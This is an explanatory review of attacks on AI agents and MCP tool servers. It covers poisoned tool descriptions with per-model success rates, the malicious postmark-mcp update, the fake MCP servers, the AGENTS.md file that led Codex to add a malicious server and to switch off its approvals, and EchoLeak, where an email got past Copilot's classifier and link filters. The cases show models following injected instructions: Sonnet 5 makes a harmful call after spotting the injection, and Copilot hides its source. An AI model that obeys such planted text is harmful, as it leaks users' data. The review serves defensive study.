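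### Results for models from 2026

Most of the models in these four benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026, including several that were new at the time. They gave each agent an honest server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a workspace containing a planted secret. Another server stood in for the attacker's and recorded everything it received. They ran 45 attack scenarios on each model, most using poisoned descriptions.

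Attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, but the rate depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

These results contradict any general rule that better models are easier to attack. Anthropic's newer models resisted far more attacks than its older ones, but attacks on Mistral's models succeeded more often against the newer Mistral Large 3 (43.7%) than against Mistral Large 2 (21.6%). Shaikh and Montaruli think the difference most likely comes from how much each company trains its models to resist such attacks. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description, whereas the models in MCPTox almost never refused. But in four of the ten successful attacks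 on Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

The planted secret reached the attacker's stand-in server in 255 of 9,215 valid runs, or 2.8%. This figure probably understates the danger, because about half of the successful attacks called one of the malicious server's own tools, which in the test only recorded the call. A real attacker would have received whatever data those calls contained.

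The low rates for the best models also warrant some caution. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.6% in this study but 70.9% in MCPTox, so a model can look safe against one set of attacks and very vulnerable to another. The 45 scenarios came from published techniques, which the newer models may have seen in training. The researchers also did not adapt the scenarios to each model, as a determined attacker would.

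*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which examines tools that web pages offer to agents, also found that success rates on recent models varied widely between attacks. When the attack depended on the wording of a tool's description, GPT-5.4 called the malicious tool in 0 to 78% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 0 to 50%. Attacks that exploited weaknesses in the protocol worked every time on both models.

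### Who should check the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli also examined 11 agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to connect models to tools, and found that none checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Attacks succeeded less often against Pydantic AI than against most of the others, at 16.6%, because it doesn't allow two tools to have the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios.

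A simple scanner, written to see what a check could achieve, flagged 20 of the 45 scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Most of its false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as advising the model to use a newer version. The scanner missed attacks written as company policy or in another language, and attacks with instructions outside the description.

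The researchers reported their findings to four organisations, and all declined to treat the problem as theirs. LangChain replied that its library should pass descriptions on exactly as received. Microsoft replied that its AutoGen framework treats tool servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said that the host's review of tool calls should protect against changed descriptions. In the WhatsApp demonstration, that review could achieve little because the dialog displayed a greeting and hid the rest of the message.

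### How attacks spread between servers

The more servers an agent has, the more permissions a malicious one can exploit. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to measure this effect. They ran 847 attack scenarios, most of them adapted from earlier benchmarks, on agents connected to MCP servers for files, code, databases and messaging. They also ran the attacks on agents that used the same tools through direct function calls, without MCP. Overall, 26.4% of attacks succeeded without MCP and 52.8% with it. For attacks that spread from one server to another, the success rate rose from 19.7% to 61.3%.

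They then varied the number of servers while keeping one under the attacker's control. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five servers, the attack also affected other servers' operations 72.4% of the time. The often-quoted 78.3% is the success rate of laboratory attacks when one of five servers is already malicious, not the share of five-server agents that are compromised.

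The same study measured what happens when the host restricts the flow of data between servers:

| Rule for data passing between servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user must approve it | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Requiring approval lowered the attack success rate by 29.6 percentage points and the task completion rate by 6.8. Moving from approval to a complete ban lowered attack success by another 23.0 points and task completion by another 25.6. A ban stops an agent from reading a configuration file through one server and then using it to query a database through another, and people connect several servers to do this kind of work. The rule of one repository per session has the same drawback.

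Approval seems to offer the better trade-off, but its figures depend on users reading each request carefully. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may get into the habit of clicking "Allow". Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation was much less effective, leaving the attack success rate at 47.2%.

The exact numbers deserve less confidence than their order. Maloyan and Namiot tested only three models, all from 2024, and newer models might resist many of the attacks. They also report that their proposed MCP extension, which asks for the user's approval by default, reduces attacks between servers to 8.7%, but that is their figure for a complete ban, not for approval.

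A rule about data passing between servers could also miss the WhatsApp attack, because the stolen chats came from the WhatsApp server and left through it. Only an instruction came from the malicious server. To stop the attack, a host would have to keep one server's descriptions out of the context while the model uses another, or check each message's recipient against the user's request, as a runtime policy could.

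## postmark-mcp: a tool server that turned malicious in an update

Whoever runs a server can also put malicious code in it. That code runs when the agent makes an ordinary request, so unlike a poisoned tool description, it can do harm without the model following a malicious instruction. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use, a package for sending email.

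Companies use Postmark to send messages such as invoices and password resets. Postmark had published the code for an official tool server on GitHub, but not on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. A developer with the username phanpak copied the code and published it on npm under the official project's name, postmark-mcp. Postmark later said it had nothing to do with the package.

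The copy worked as promised for 15 versions. On 17 September, version 1.0.16 added one line that put an outside address in the BCC field of every email, so the developer secretly received everything the agent sent. Koi's automated scanner flagged the change. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer didn't answer and deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but existing ones kept working.

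According to The Hacker News (2025), phanpak uploaded the package on 15 September, only two days before the malicious release, whereas Koi warned that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. A listing by the security company ReversingLabs from the end of that month gives version 1.0.9 an age of 14 days, which is consistent with this timeline. Users probably chose the package more for its familiar name and Postmark's working code than for any track record.

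### Downloads and victims

The Hacker News reported that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. This figure covers every version, including the harmless ones. It also includes downloads by automated systems that copy or scan new packages, and it counts a user who installs several versions more than once.

Koi called its larger figures a "guestimate". It started with 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and counted each of those as one organisation, which gave 300. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 a day. Koi gave no basis for the 20%. If the share were 2%, the estimate would fall to 30 organisations and 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

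The total was barely more than one week's worth, so the weekly rate is also weak evidence of a steady flow of new users. The public database OSV recorded the package as malicious when it was only 11 days old (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Neither Koi nor Postmark gave a confirmed number of victims.

### Why the model and the user noticed nothing

Suppose a user asks an agent to email an invoice to a customer. The model reads an accurate description of the sending tool and generates a call with the customer's address and the right text. If the host asks for approval, the user sees the correct details and agrees. The server then adds the attacker's address as a BCC when it passes the message to Postmark, and reports that the email was sent. The attacker's address never enters the model's context, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would make the same call.

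The postmark-mcp server changed the message after the user had approved it, so the approval dialog showed no sign of the change. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a careful user could have found the stolen chats by scrolling across the dialog.

The user's original approval of the server also still applied after the update. People approve a server by name, and a host's settings often give only the package's name or specify the latest version. The package manager can then install a new release without further approval. Security researchers call a harmful change after approval a "rug pull". The rug pull in the WhatsApp demonstration changed the fact-of-the-day tool's description, while the one in postmark-mcp changed the server's code.

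Official tool servers can also have malicious versions. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three versions of Postman's tool server as malicious. Postman is an unrelated company that makes software for testing web services. The versions appeared under its own name on npm, so checking the publisher would not have revealed a problem.

### What a local server can reach

A remote tool server runs on its operator's computers and works with the data and credentials it receives. A local server, such as postmark-mcp, is a program that the host starts on the user's machine. Unless something restricts it, the operating system gives it the same rights as any other program the user starts, so it can read the user's documents and stored keys, run other programs and connect to the internet. MCP's separation between servers limits what the host sends to each one, but not what a server's code does on the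 machine. A malicious local server can therefore misuse anything the user's account can access, even if its only tool reports the weather.

The host also has to start a local server before it can get the list of tools the server offers. The server's code therefore runs before the model has generated any tool call for the user to approve.

Two fake servers on GitHub exploited this. The security company Apiiro reported them in late November 2026, and The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes its findings. The servers supposedly checked a user's trading points on the Lighter and Aster cryptocurrency exchanges. A user had to copy one from GitHub and add it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. When the agent started the server, a hidden task also started. In Apiiro's test on Windows, this task fetched an encrypted payload after about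 18 seconds, before the agent had called any tool.

The malware stole data and monitored the clipboard. When the user copied a cryptocurrency address, the malware replaced it with one of 23 addresses belonging to the attackers. Those addresses had received about $49,900, excluding transfers between the attackers' own wallets. That sum doesn't measure the harm done by the two servers, because it counts payments into the wallets rather than victims' losses, and because the same operation had 36 live repositories, most of them offering other things, such as trading bots, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026).

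### An instruction file that registered a server

An attacker can also get the agent to add the server. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a file named AGENTS.md that the company had found in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents look for files with this name because developers use them for project instructions. This one resembled routine engineering guidelines, but a section near the end contained the attack. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, refuses a short request to install the same package, so the file's length and dull tone mattered.

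When Forever's researchers opened Codex in a folder with the file and gave it any task, Codex added the attacker's tool server to its own settings. Starting that server installed a malicious npm package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would start the server again in any folder, without the attacker having to fool the model again.

The malware, or a harmless stand-in for it, ran in more than 90% of Forever's attempts. Most attempts used the stand-in, which opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated machine. On the customer's computer, Forever's product blocked the installation before any code ran.

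Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever showed that a web page can save such a file without a click. Marc David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) adds that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default, while Brave asks first. For the file to take effect, the user must still start an agent in the folder where it was saved. Forever found that about half of its customers do this, but David could not verify the figure independently.

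Forever's argument that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are meant to follow these files, seems too pessimistic. A host could prevent the agent from editing its own list of servers and require a person to confirm each addition in a window the agent can't operate. Asking the model to be careful is a weaker defense. According to Markovic, Claude Code normally asks for approval of suspicious changes to its settings and often refuses them. Yet in about half of Forever's tests, a different planted file still got it to send the user's login token to the researchers' server.

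### Registries

A registry can stop a stranger from passing off a copy of a server as a company's own by requiring publishers to prove that they control the company's web domain or GitHub account. npm had no such requirement for the name postmark-mcp, so the first person to claim it got it.

Many catalogues of tool servers do even less. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 listed servers. Some listings pointed to expired domains, which a stranger could buy and use to answer agents' requests. Island, another security company, found more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories posing as MCP servers or as "skills", which are add-ons for agents. Public catalogues listed them more than 600 times. Straiker traced a malicious copy of a server for the Oura health-tracking ring to MCP Market, where it appeared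 next to genuine projects.

A tool server's popularity is a poor substitute for vetting it. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories behind the fake cryptocurrency servers, 1,222 looked like part of a batch created for that purpose. One of the operation's repositories ranked first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run.

### Fixed versions

Verifying the publisher doesn't protect a user from a later malicious update. The user can guard against one by pinning the server, which means naming one exact version in the settings. npm doesn't let a publisher reuse a version number for different code, so a user who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless version.

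However, pinning would have protected only people who installed the package in its first two days. Someone who first installed it on 18 September and pinned the newest release would have pinned the malicious one. A waiting period would have worked better. Some package managers can refuse any release younger than a chosen age, and a 14-day minimum would have blocked version 1.0.16, since OSV's record appeared nine days after that release. This works only if someone else finds the malware before the wait ends, as Koi did with its scanner.

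Pinning and waiting also delay fixes for accidental flaws. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned servers they know from their training data, and that serious flaws in those servers go unrepaired. A pin covers only the server's own code, so an attacker can still reach the machine through a package the server relies on unless the user pins those packages too.

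### Hashed descriptions and fresh approval

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a text or file. Changing even one character of the input gives a different hash. A host can store the hash of each tool's name, description and schema when the user approves the tool, then recalculate it whenever the server sends its list of tools. If the hashes differ, the host blocks the tool until the user approves the new version.

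This would have caught the fact-of-the-day tool when it changed its description, but not postmark-mcp, because the new line was in the code. A host could also hash the files of a local server, but every legitimate update changes those too, so a mismatch doesn't show that an update is malicious. With a remote server, the host has no files to check, and the operator can change the code at any time without changing the descriptions.

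Asking users to approve each update helps only if they can judge the change. A programmer who compared postmark-mcp 1.0.16 with the previous version would have seen one new line containing an unfamiliar email address. Most users don't read code, though, and someone who followed every release would have faced about 15 approval requests in two days, only one of which mattered. A company can get better results by having one reviewer check updates for everyone.

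### Sandboxing

A sandbox restricts which files a program can read, which other programs it can start and which internet addresses it can contact. This limits the damage even when nobody knows the program is malicious. If the fake cryptocurrency servers had run in a sandbox with no access to the user's browser data or clipboard, they would have found little to steal. Limiting them to a short list of permitted addresses could also have stopped them from downloading the payload.

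The sandbox has to cover the tool server and everything it starts. The planted AGENTS.md file bypassed Codex's own restrictions by having the server use a macOS program launcher, which ran the installation outside Codex's control. The file also contained instructions for Codex to open a second session with its approval prompts and isolation turned off.

Even a strict sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark would not have stopped postmark-mcp from stealing emails. The server needed that connection and a credential to send any email, and they were enough for the theft because Postmark itself delivered the hidden copies. To catch the copies, a separate program would have had to compare the recipients of each outgoing email with those in the agent's tool call.

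### Attested admission

MCP has no standard step at which a host decides whether it may use a particular server. In May 2026, Alfredo Metere of Enclawed, a company that sells a secured agent system, proposed one in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*. Each server's operator would publish a short signed document at a standard web address, giving the server's identity, publisher and version, and the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. The organisation running the host would keep a list of the signing keys it trusts and the data levels each key may be used to approve.

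Before using the server, the host makes these checks and refuses at the first failure:

1. The document is readable and describes an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and identifies the signer's key.
3. The key is on the host's list and has not expired.
4. The list allows this key to vouch for the level that the document claims.
5. The signature matches the document's contents.
6. The level is at least as high as the call requires.
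7. If the document names the web hosts it is valid for, the server is on one of them.

For example, Metere's default scale ranks internal data 1, confidential data 2 and restricted data 3. A server signed for confidential data can take calls that require level 1 or 2, but not level 3. The fourth check prevents a signer from claiming a higher level than the organisation has allowed. The seventh prevents an attacker from copying a valid document to another server.

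The host keeps a list of permitted tools for each admitted server and blocks calls to any other tool before they reach the network. An agent could then search a Gmail account and write drafts, but an injected instruction to delete every message would fail. The host enforces all these checks in the proposal's strict mode, but in open mode it only warns about servers that fail them.

Metere had a small language model generate 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list, along with 14,378 forged documents. The host rejected them all, which is good evidence that the software works as designed. That result was likely, though, because the list accepts only exact names and the model had no trusted key to sign the documents with. Metere did not test a properly signed server that misbehaves, and states that the proposal does not protect against one that does harm through its permitted tools.

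postmark-mcp would have been such a server if a trusted signer had vouched for it, because sending email was exactly what its users wanted to permit. The scheme could have exposed it as an impostor, provided that Postmark signed its real server and the host trusted only Postmark's key for it. But the signature covers a version number that the publisher supplies, with no hash of the code, so an operator can change what the server does and keep using the same document. Metere leaves a way to revoke a document for future work. Local servers pose a further problem, since they have no web address of their own and can present the document only once they are running, by which time the fake cryptocurrency servers would already have started their malware.

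## Agent Smith: a scan for flaws in deployed tool servers

A tool server built without malicious intent can still be dangerous if its programmer has made a mistake that an attacker can exploit. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program they call SCAN-MCP to search the code of 10,121 tool servers for such mistakes. It reported 27,123 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 124 of the 150 they tested by hand. They assumed that the attacker can read a server's public code and call its tools, directly or by prompting an agent, but can't change the code.

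### How the scan worked

Between April and July 2025, Zha and colleagues collected 17,972 candidate projects from GitHub and four online catalogues of tool servers. They removed 3,699 that had dead links or no working way to start a server, 3,450 that offered no tools, and 702 duplicates. The remaining servers together offered 90,200 tools. The researchers studied copies of the code and never contacted a running server, so some servers may have had no users.

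SCAN-MCP first looks for the function that implements each tool. A language model suggests a function, and ordinary software checks the suggestion against the source code. This step failed for 10.7% of the tools, which the researchers left out. A model then lists where outside input enters each tool and where the tool does something risky, such as writing a file or running a command. If the input can reach a risky action, the tool may have a flaw.

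To find flaws that involve several tools, the model judges, for every ordered pair of tools on the same server, whether the first could supply something the second uses, such as a file, or create a condition the second needs. A server with 10 tools has 10 × 9 = 90 pairs. The program joins the linked pairs into chains of up to four tools and keeps the chains that begin with untrusted input and end in a risky action.

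Finally, the model writes a test for each possible flaw, specifying which calls to make and what should happen, such as a new file appearing. SCAN-MCP reports a possible flaw only if it has such a test. A person still has to run the test to confirm the flaw.

### Two checked tools that are unsafe together

In the main example from Zha and colleagues, a server has two tools. `execute_command` runs commands on the computer but rejects any that contain a forbidden word, such as the command for deleting files. `write_file` saves text to a file. Suppose `write_file` also has a check that only lets it save files inside the project folder.

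If an attacker uses `execute_command` to try to delete the user's documents, the tool blocks the request. The attacker instead uses `write_file` to save a script containing the deletion command in the project folder, where the check allows it. The attacker then uses `execute_command` to run the script by name. This request contains no forbidden word, so the tool runs the script, which deletes the documents.

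Both checks worked as their programmers intended. One examined where the text was going and the other examined the wording of the command, but neither examined the contents of a file about to run. A conventional code analyser would miss the problem because neither function calls the other. They are connected only when an agent or an attacker writes a file with one tool and then runs it with the other.

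Adding more forbidden words to `execute_command` would not help, because the attacker can put any of them in the script. If the script ran in a sandbox limited to the project folder, it could delete only the project's own files.

Chains can be dangerous even without a tool for running commands. Zha and colleagues tested a server that lets an agent control a web browser. The agent opened an attacker's page, clicked its button for choosing a file, and uploaded a private file from the computer. The maintainers of a widely used server of this kind first told the researchers the problem was outside their project's security scope, but fixed it about two weeks later.

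### What the 27,123 findings mean

About 31% of the reported findings involved a chain of tools:

| Type of flaw | One tool | Chain of tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control, such as access to too many files | 4,933 | 4,178 | 9,111 |
| Injection, such as running an attacker's commands | 6,384 | 2,285 | 8,669 |
| Insecure design | 2,547 | 1,070 | 3,617 |
| Making the server contact an address the attacker chooses | 2,836 | 231 | 3,067 |
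| Other | 2,001 | 658 | 2,659 |
| Total | 18,701 | 8,422 | 27,123 |

To estimate the error rate, Zha and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language, in which SCAN-MCP had reported 150 findings. They ran tests on isolated virtual machines and confirmed 105 of 130 single-tool findings and 19 of 20 chains. Some of the 26 unconfirmed findings (17.3%) may be real, because a few tests needed an account or a storage service that the researchers didn't have. They also ran the last tool of each confirmed chain by itself, and the harmful effect never occurred.

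If the same share of all findings were real, there would be about 22,400 flaws. But the sample was not typical. Its servers averaged 1.5 findings each, compared with 2.7 across the whole collection. Servers with at least 50 tools accounted for 30.9% of all reported chains but none of the chains in the sample. One coding mistake can also produce several findings. Zha and colleagues therefore treat the total as a sign of risk, not a measure of how common flaws are.

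SCAN-MCP also misses real flaws. When the researchers turned off its filters, it reported 519 findings in the same 100 servers, and they confirmed 168 of them, including 44 that the filters had removed. Tencent's scanner found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP had not. The study also left out chains across several servers, although agents often use several at once.

Most of the flaws are types that programmers knew about long before AI agents. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 24 flaws in MCP software and likewise found that most of those in servers came from passing unchecked input to a command or file operation. Finding such flaws is becoming cheap for attackers. Zha and colleagues estimate that matching all 90,200 tools to their code would cost $631 in model fees.

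### Servers open to the internet

Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports in *MCP Servers on the Internet* that 12,520 services answered its scanner without a login on 28 April 2026. By 6 May the count had passed 21,000. Censys had begun collecting this data only on 24 April, so the rise may partly reflect a more complete scan.

The scanner requested a list of what each service offered but never called a tool. Censys then grouped the services by the names of their tools, placing 1,056 under querying databases and 687 under controlling a computer. About 90 had tools with names such as `run_command`. A name doesn't prove that the tool works, and some tools may require a password when called. Censys concluded that one server, which seemed to offer a company's production settings and API keys, was probably a decoy or a test.

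*Exposed by Design* (2026) describes tests on live servers and reports that 91.8% of those audited did not use OAuth, the standard behind MCP's optional authorization. It also reports that 41.6% of the servers disappeared between two scans about 72 hours apart, so a count from any one day soon goes out of date. Many of the servers that disappeared may have been short-lived experiments.

### The dispute over launching local servers

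A host starts a local tool server by running a command stored in its settings. MCP's official software kits run whatever command they receive. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described products that let outsiders change this command and so run their own programs on the host's machine. In some web applications, an attacker could do this without an account. In the code editor Windsurf, injected text could lead the agent to edit the settings file. According to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the editor ran the new command without asking the user.

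OX ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten affected products, three of which had been patched by the time it published. Its estimate of "up to 200,000" vulnerable installations is much less certain than those results. OX sells software that detects the problem.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to OX, the company replied that the behaviour was expected, that the way MCP launches local servers is a secure default, and that developers are responsible for checking the input. LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour intentional.

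Anthropic is right that software for starting programs has to run commands, and a developer who lets strangers choose the command would create the same problem without MCP. But so many products contain this mistake that a safer default in the official kits could prevent a lot of harm. OX suggested that the kits accept only commands from an approved list. This would help but would not be enough. One product, Upsonic, already had such a list, and OX got around it by passing harmful arguments to permitted programs that install and run packages.

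### Abandoned servers that agents still install

Some flaws remain because nobody maintains the server. Researchers at the security company Glow read transcripts of real coding sessions and found that coding agents install abandoned servers, as Zorz reported in November 2026. In one session, a developer asked for a GitHub tool server, and the agent chose an old one from Anthropic instead of the one that GitHub maintains. In another, the agent looked up a package, saw a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

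In 98% of the sessions, the agent had apparently taken the package's name from the model's training data. But Glow studied only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the figure doesn't show how often agents do so.

Glow found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a browser. An injected instruction can make the server start any program in place of the browser, and the user's permission to browse the web also covers this. The maintainers replied that they had archived the code in May 2025 and would not fix it, though they would consider adding a warning to the package. Glow had seen no attacks using these flaws.

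### Comparing the counts

These measurements are sometimes cited together as evidence of how insecure tool servers are, but they count different things:

| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues | 27,123 | Possible flaws in public code, most of them untested |
| Censys | 12,520 | Running services that answered without a login |
| OX Security | Up to 200,000 | An estimate of installations with the launching flaw |
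| Zorz, reporting Glow's research | More than 17.3 million | Downloads of abandoned packages since July 2025 |

The counts don't show whether a server holds valuable permissions. A tool that only reads a company's payroll database could be more useful to an attacker than one that runs commands on an empty test machine. A researcher would need to know which credentials each server holds and what they allow. The counts also don't show whether anyone has exploited a server, and finding that out usually requires the owner's logs.

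### Langflow and the credentials in its process

Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents, shows how much a server's credentials matter. Users connect components on a screen to make a workflow, which Langflow can offer to other agents as a tool over MCP. In October 2026 IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed two critical flaws that an attacker could exploit without an account. One let the attacker bypass the login, and the other let the attacker run code (The Hacker News, *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers*, 2026).

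*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a way to attack Langflow, which had an automatic login setting, on by default, that gave administrator access to anyone who requested it. An attacker could use that access to list Langflow's tools over MCP, create a workflow containing Python code, and have the server run it.

A missing login check and a way to run code are conventional flaws. On a server that held no credentials, they would give the attacker control of one computer. But Langflow often holds database passwords, cloud credentials and keys for AI services, because its workflows need them. The attacker's code runs with the same access as Langflow, so it can read these credentials and send them out. The attacker can then use the other services directly. Updating Langflow doesn't cancel stolen credentials, so the owner also has to replace them.

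Attackers look for these credentials. The security company Sysdig set up decoy servers after an earlier Langflow flaw was disclosed in March 2026. The first attack came about 20 hours after the disclosure, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). The most persistent attacker copied the server's environment variables, where programs often keep their credentials, and searched for files that might contain more. The decoys don't show how many real owners have had credentials stolen.

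By 30 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed six other Langflow flaws as exploited, but neither of the two new ones. Version 1.13.0 fixes both new flaws and turns automatic login off by default. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) describes a different flaw in that version. The storage areas for users and for workflows can end up with the same name, so someone with an ordinary account may be able to read or change data without permission.

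### Asana's leak between customers

Keeping users' data apart matters even more when many organisations share one server. In June 2025 Asana, a maker of project management software, found a bug in the tool server it had released the month before. The bug could have exposed one organisation's data to the server's users in other organisations. Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks.

This shared server can reach every customer's data, so it has to identify which organisation each request comes from and return only that organisation's records. If it gets this wrong, an honest user's ordinary question can return another company's plans, even without an attacker or injected instruction. Customers can't prevent the leak by narrowing their own agents' permissions, because the fault lies in the server's access.

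The scans described above would probably have missed this bug. SCAN-MCP needs public source code. Censys looked for servers that answered without a login, and Asana's customers had to sign in. The operator can reduce the danger by having the database check each customer's identity, instead of giving the server one credential for everyone's data. A mistake in the server's code would then lead to a refused request instead of a leak.

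## EchoLeak: an assistant that could search everything its user could read

Asana's server could give one customer's records to another, but an assistant can also leak data when it retrieves only documents its user is entitled to read. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes such a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Itay Ravia's team, Aim Labs, found that an outsider could send an employee one email and later receive confidential information from that employee's Copilot. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

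### From the inbox to the attacker's server

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and puts the most relevant passages in the model's context. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, so an outsider could add text to the material that Copilot searched.

The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends the employee an email that resembles a set of guides to office matters, such as taking leave, so that Copilot will retrieve it for many different questions.
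2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question. The search returns the email alongside internal documents, and both enter the context.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in the context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

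Copilot couldn't send email, so the attack sent data out by loading an image. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, although they did have to use Copilot.

### The safeguards that failed

Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for instructions aimed at an AI system. Aim Labs got past it by wording the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioning Copilot. Even a stricter classifier would have trouble telling such an email from ordinary office mail, which is full of instructions to people.

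Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, since a link's address can carry data. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one. A link written that way could leak data if the employee clicked it. The filter also missed images written in the less common way, and a browser loads images without a click.

The browser would load images on Copilot's page only from an approved list of sites. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch any web address it received. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's site. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it required the employee to accept an invitation.

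Copilot normally cites its sources, and a citation might have led the employee to the strange email. But the email told its reader never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed that instruction.

### What Microsoft fixed

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both published on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 in its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. Microsoft also states there that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that customers do not need to do anything, but it does not explain what it changed.

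*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts.

No customer is known to have lost data. The advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Outsiders can't check Microsoft's records, but Aim Labs didn't know of any victims either. Before the fix, most organisations with Copilot were probably at risk, because Aim Labs knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack.

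Willison (2025) considered EchoLeak an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products, and another case of the lethal trifecta. Microsoft has since fixed other flaws of this type in Copilot, including one described in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* that could also have disclosed information to an outsider.

### The employee's rights and the outsider's words

Copilot searched with the employee's full reading rights, which was reasonable in itself because an assistant that can't see its user's files isn't much use. But Copilot also put an outsider's words in the same context as internal documents, and the model then used the employee's rights to do what the outsider wanted. This is the confused deputy problem again, with Copilot in place of the Tymshare compiler.

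The attack could leak anything in the context, including the chat history and the documents retrieved for the employee's question. A question about office parking would have exposed less than one about a merger. Retrieval was limited to documents the employee could open, but any of those might be retrieved for some question. If a company had left its payroll folder open to all staff, an attack on any employee could have exposed it.

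### Filtering before or after the search

A company that builds its own retrieval store has to recreate these reading rights there, because an embedding doesn't include permissions. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) gives the example of a hospital store where doctors may read only the clinical notes and administrators only the billing records.

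The simplest method is to search everything and then discard the results that the user isn't allowed to read. Suppose a store holds 10,000 passages, an employee is allowed to read 500 of them, and the search returns the five closest matches. If permissions are unrelated to topic, each result has a 5% chance of being readable. The employee will get nothing about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), even if the store holds many useful passages that they are allowed to read.

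The software can compensate by fetching more results. Han and colleagues calculate how many more with an inflation factor, rounded up to a whole number:

λ = passages in the index ÷ passages in the index that the user may read

Here λ is 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20, so the software fetches 20 × 5 = 100 results to find an average of five that the employee can read. The employee will get fewer than five about 44% of the time. In a real store, permissions also depend on topic. If the 100 passages nearest to a question about redundancies are all confidential, the employee will miss a public guide ranked 101st.

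Filtering before the search avoids this problem. The software first selects the 500 readable passages and compares the query only with those. This is fast for 500 passages, but with millions the search has to follow links between neighbouring passages in the store's approximate index. Removing the forbidden passages can break the paths between permitted ones, so the search may miss good matches. Some newer indexes add extra links to prevent this.

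A company can also build a separate index for each role. Every search then covers only permitted passages, but the company must store a passage several times if several roles share it. In a small example with three roles, Han and colleagues found that this took 1.5 times the storage. They propose duplicating some groups of passages up to a storage limit and merging others. They also find that searching one index and filtering the results afterwards is more efficient when a user may read most of the store.

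### What a missing result gives away

Filtering after the search can also reveal that a hidden document exists. Suppose a manager may read 9,950 of the same 10,000 passages, and the software fetches only five results before filtering. Most of her questions return all five. A question about closing the Leeds office returns two, so she can infer that three passages she may not read were among the closest matches. If the same question about the York office returns five, she can reasonably guess that Leeds is the office at risk. Filtering before the search would have returned five results for both questions.

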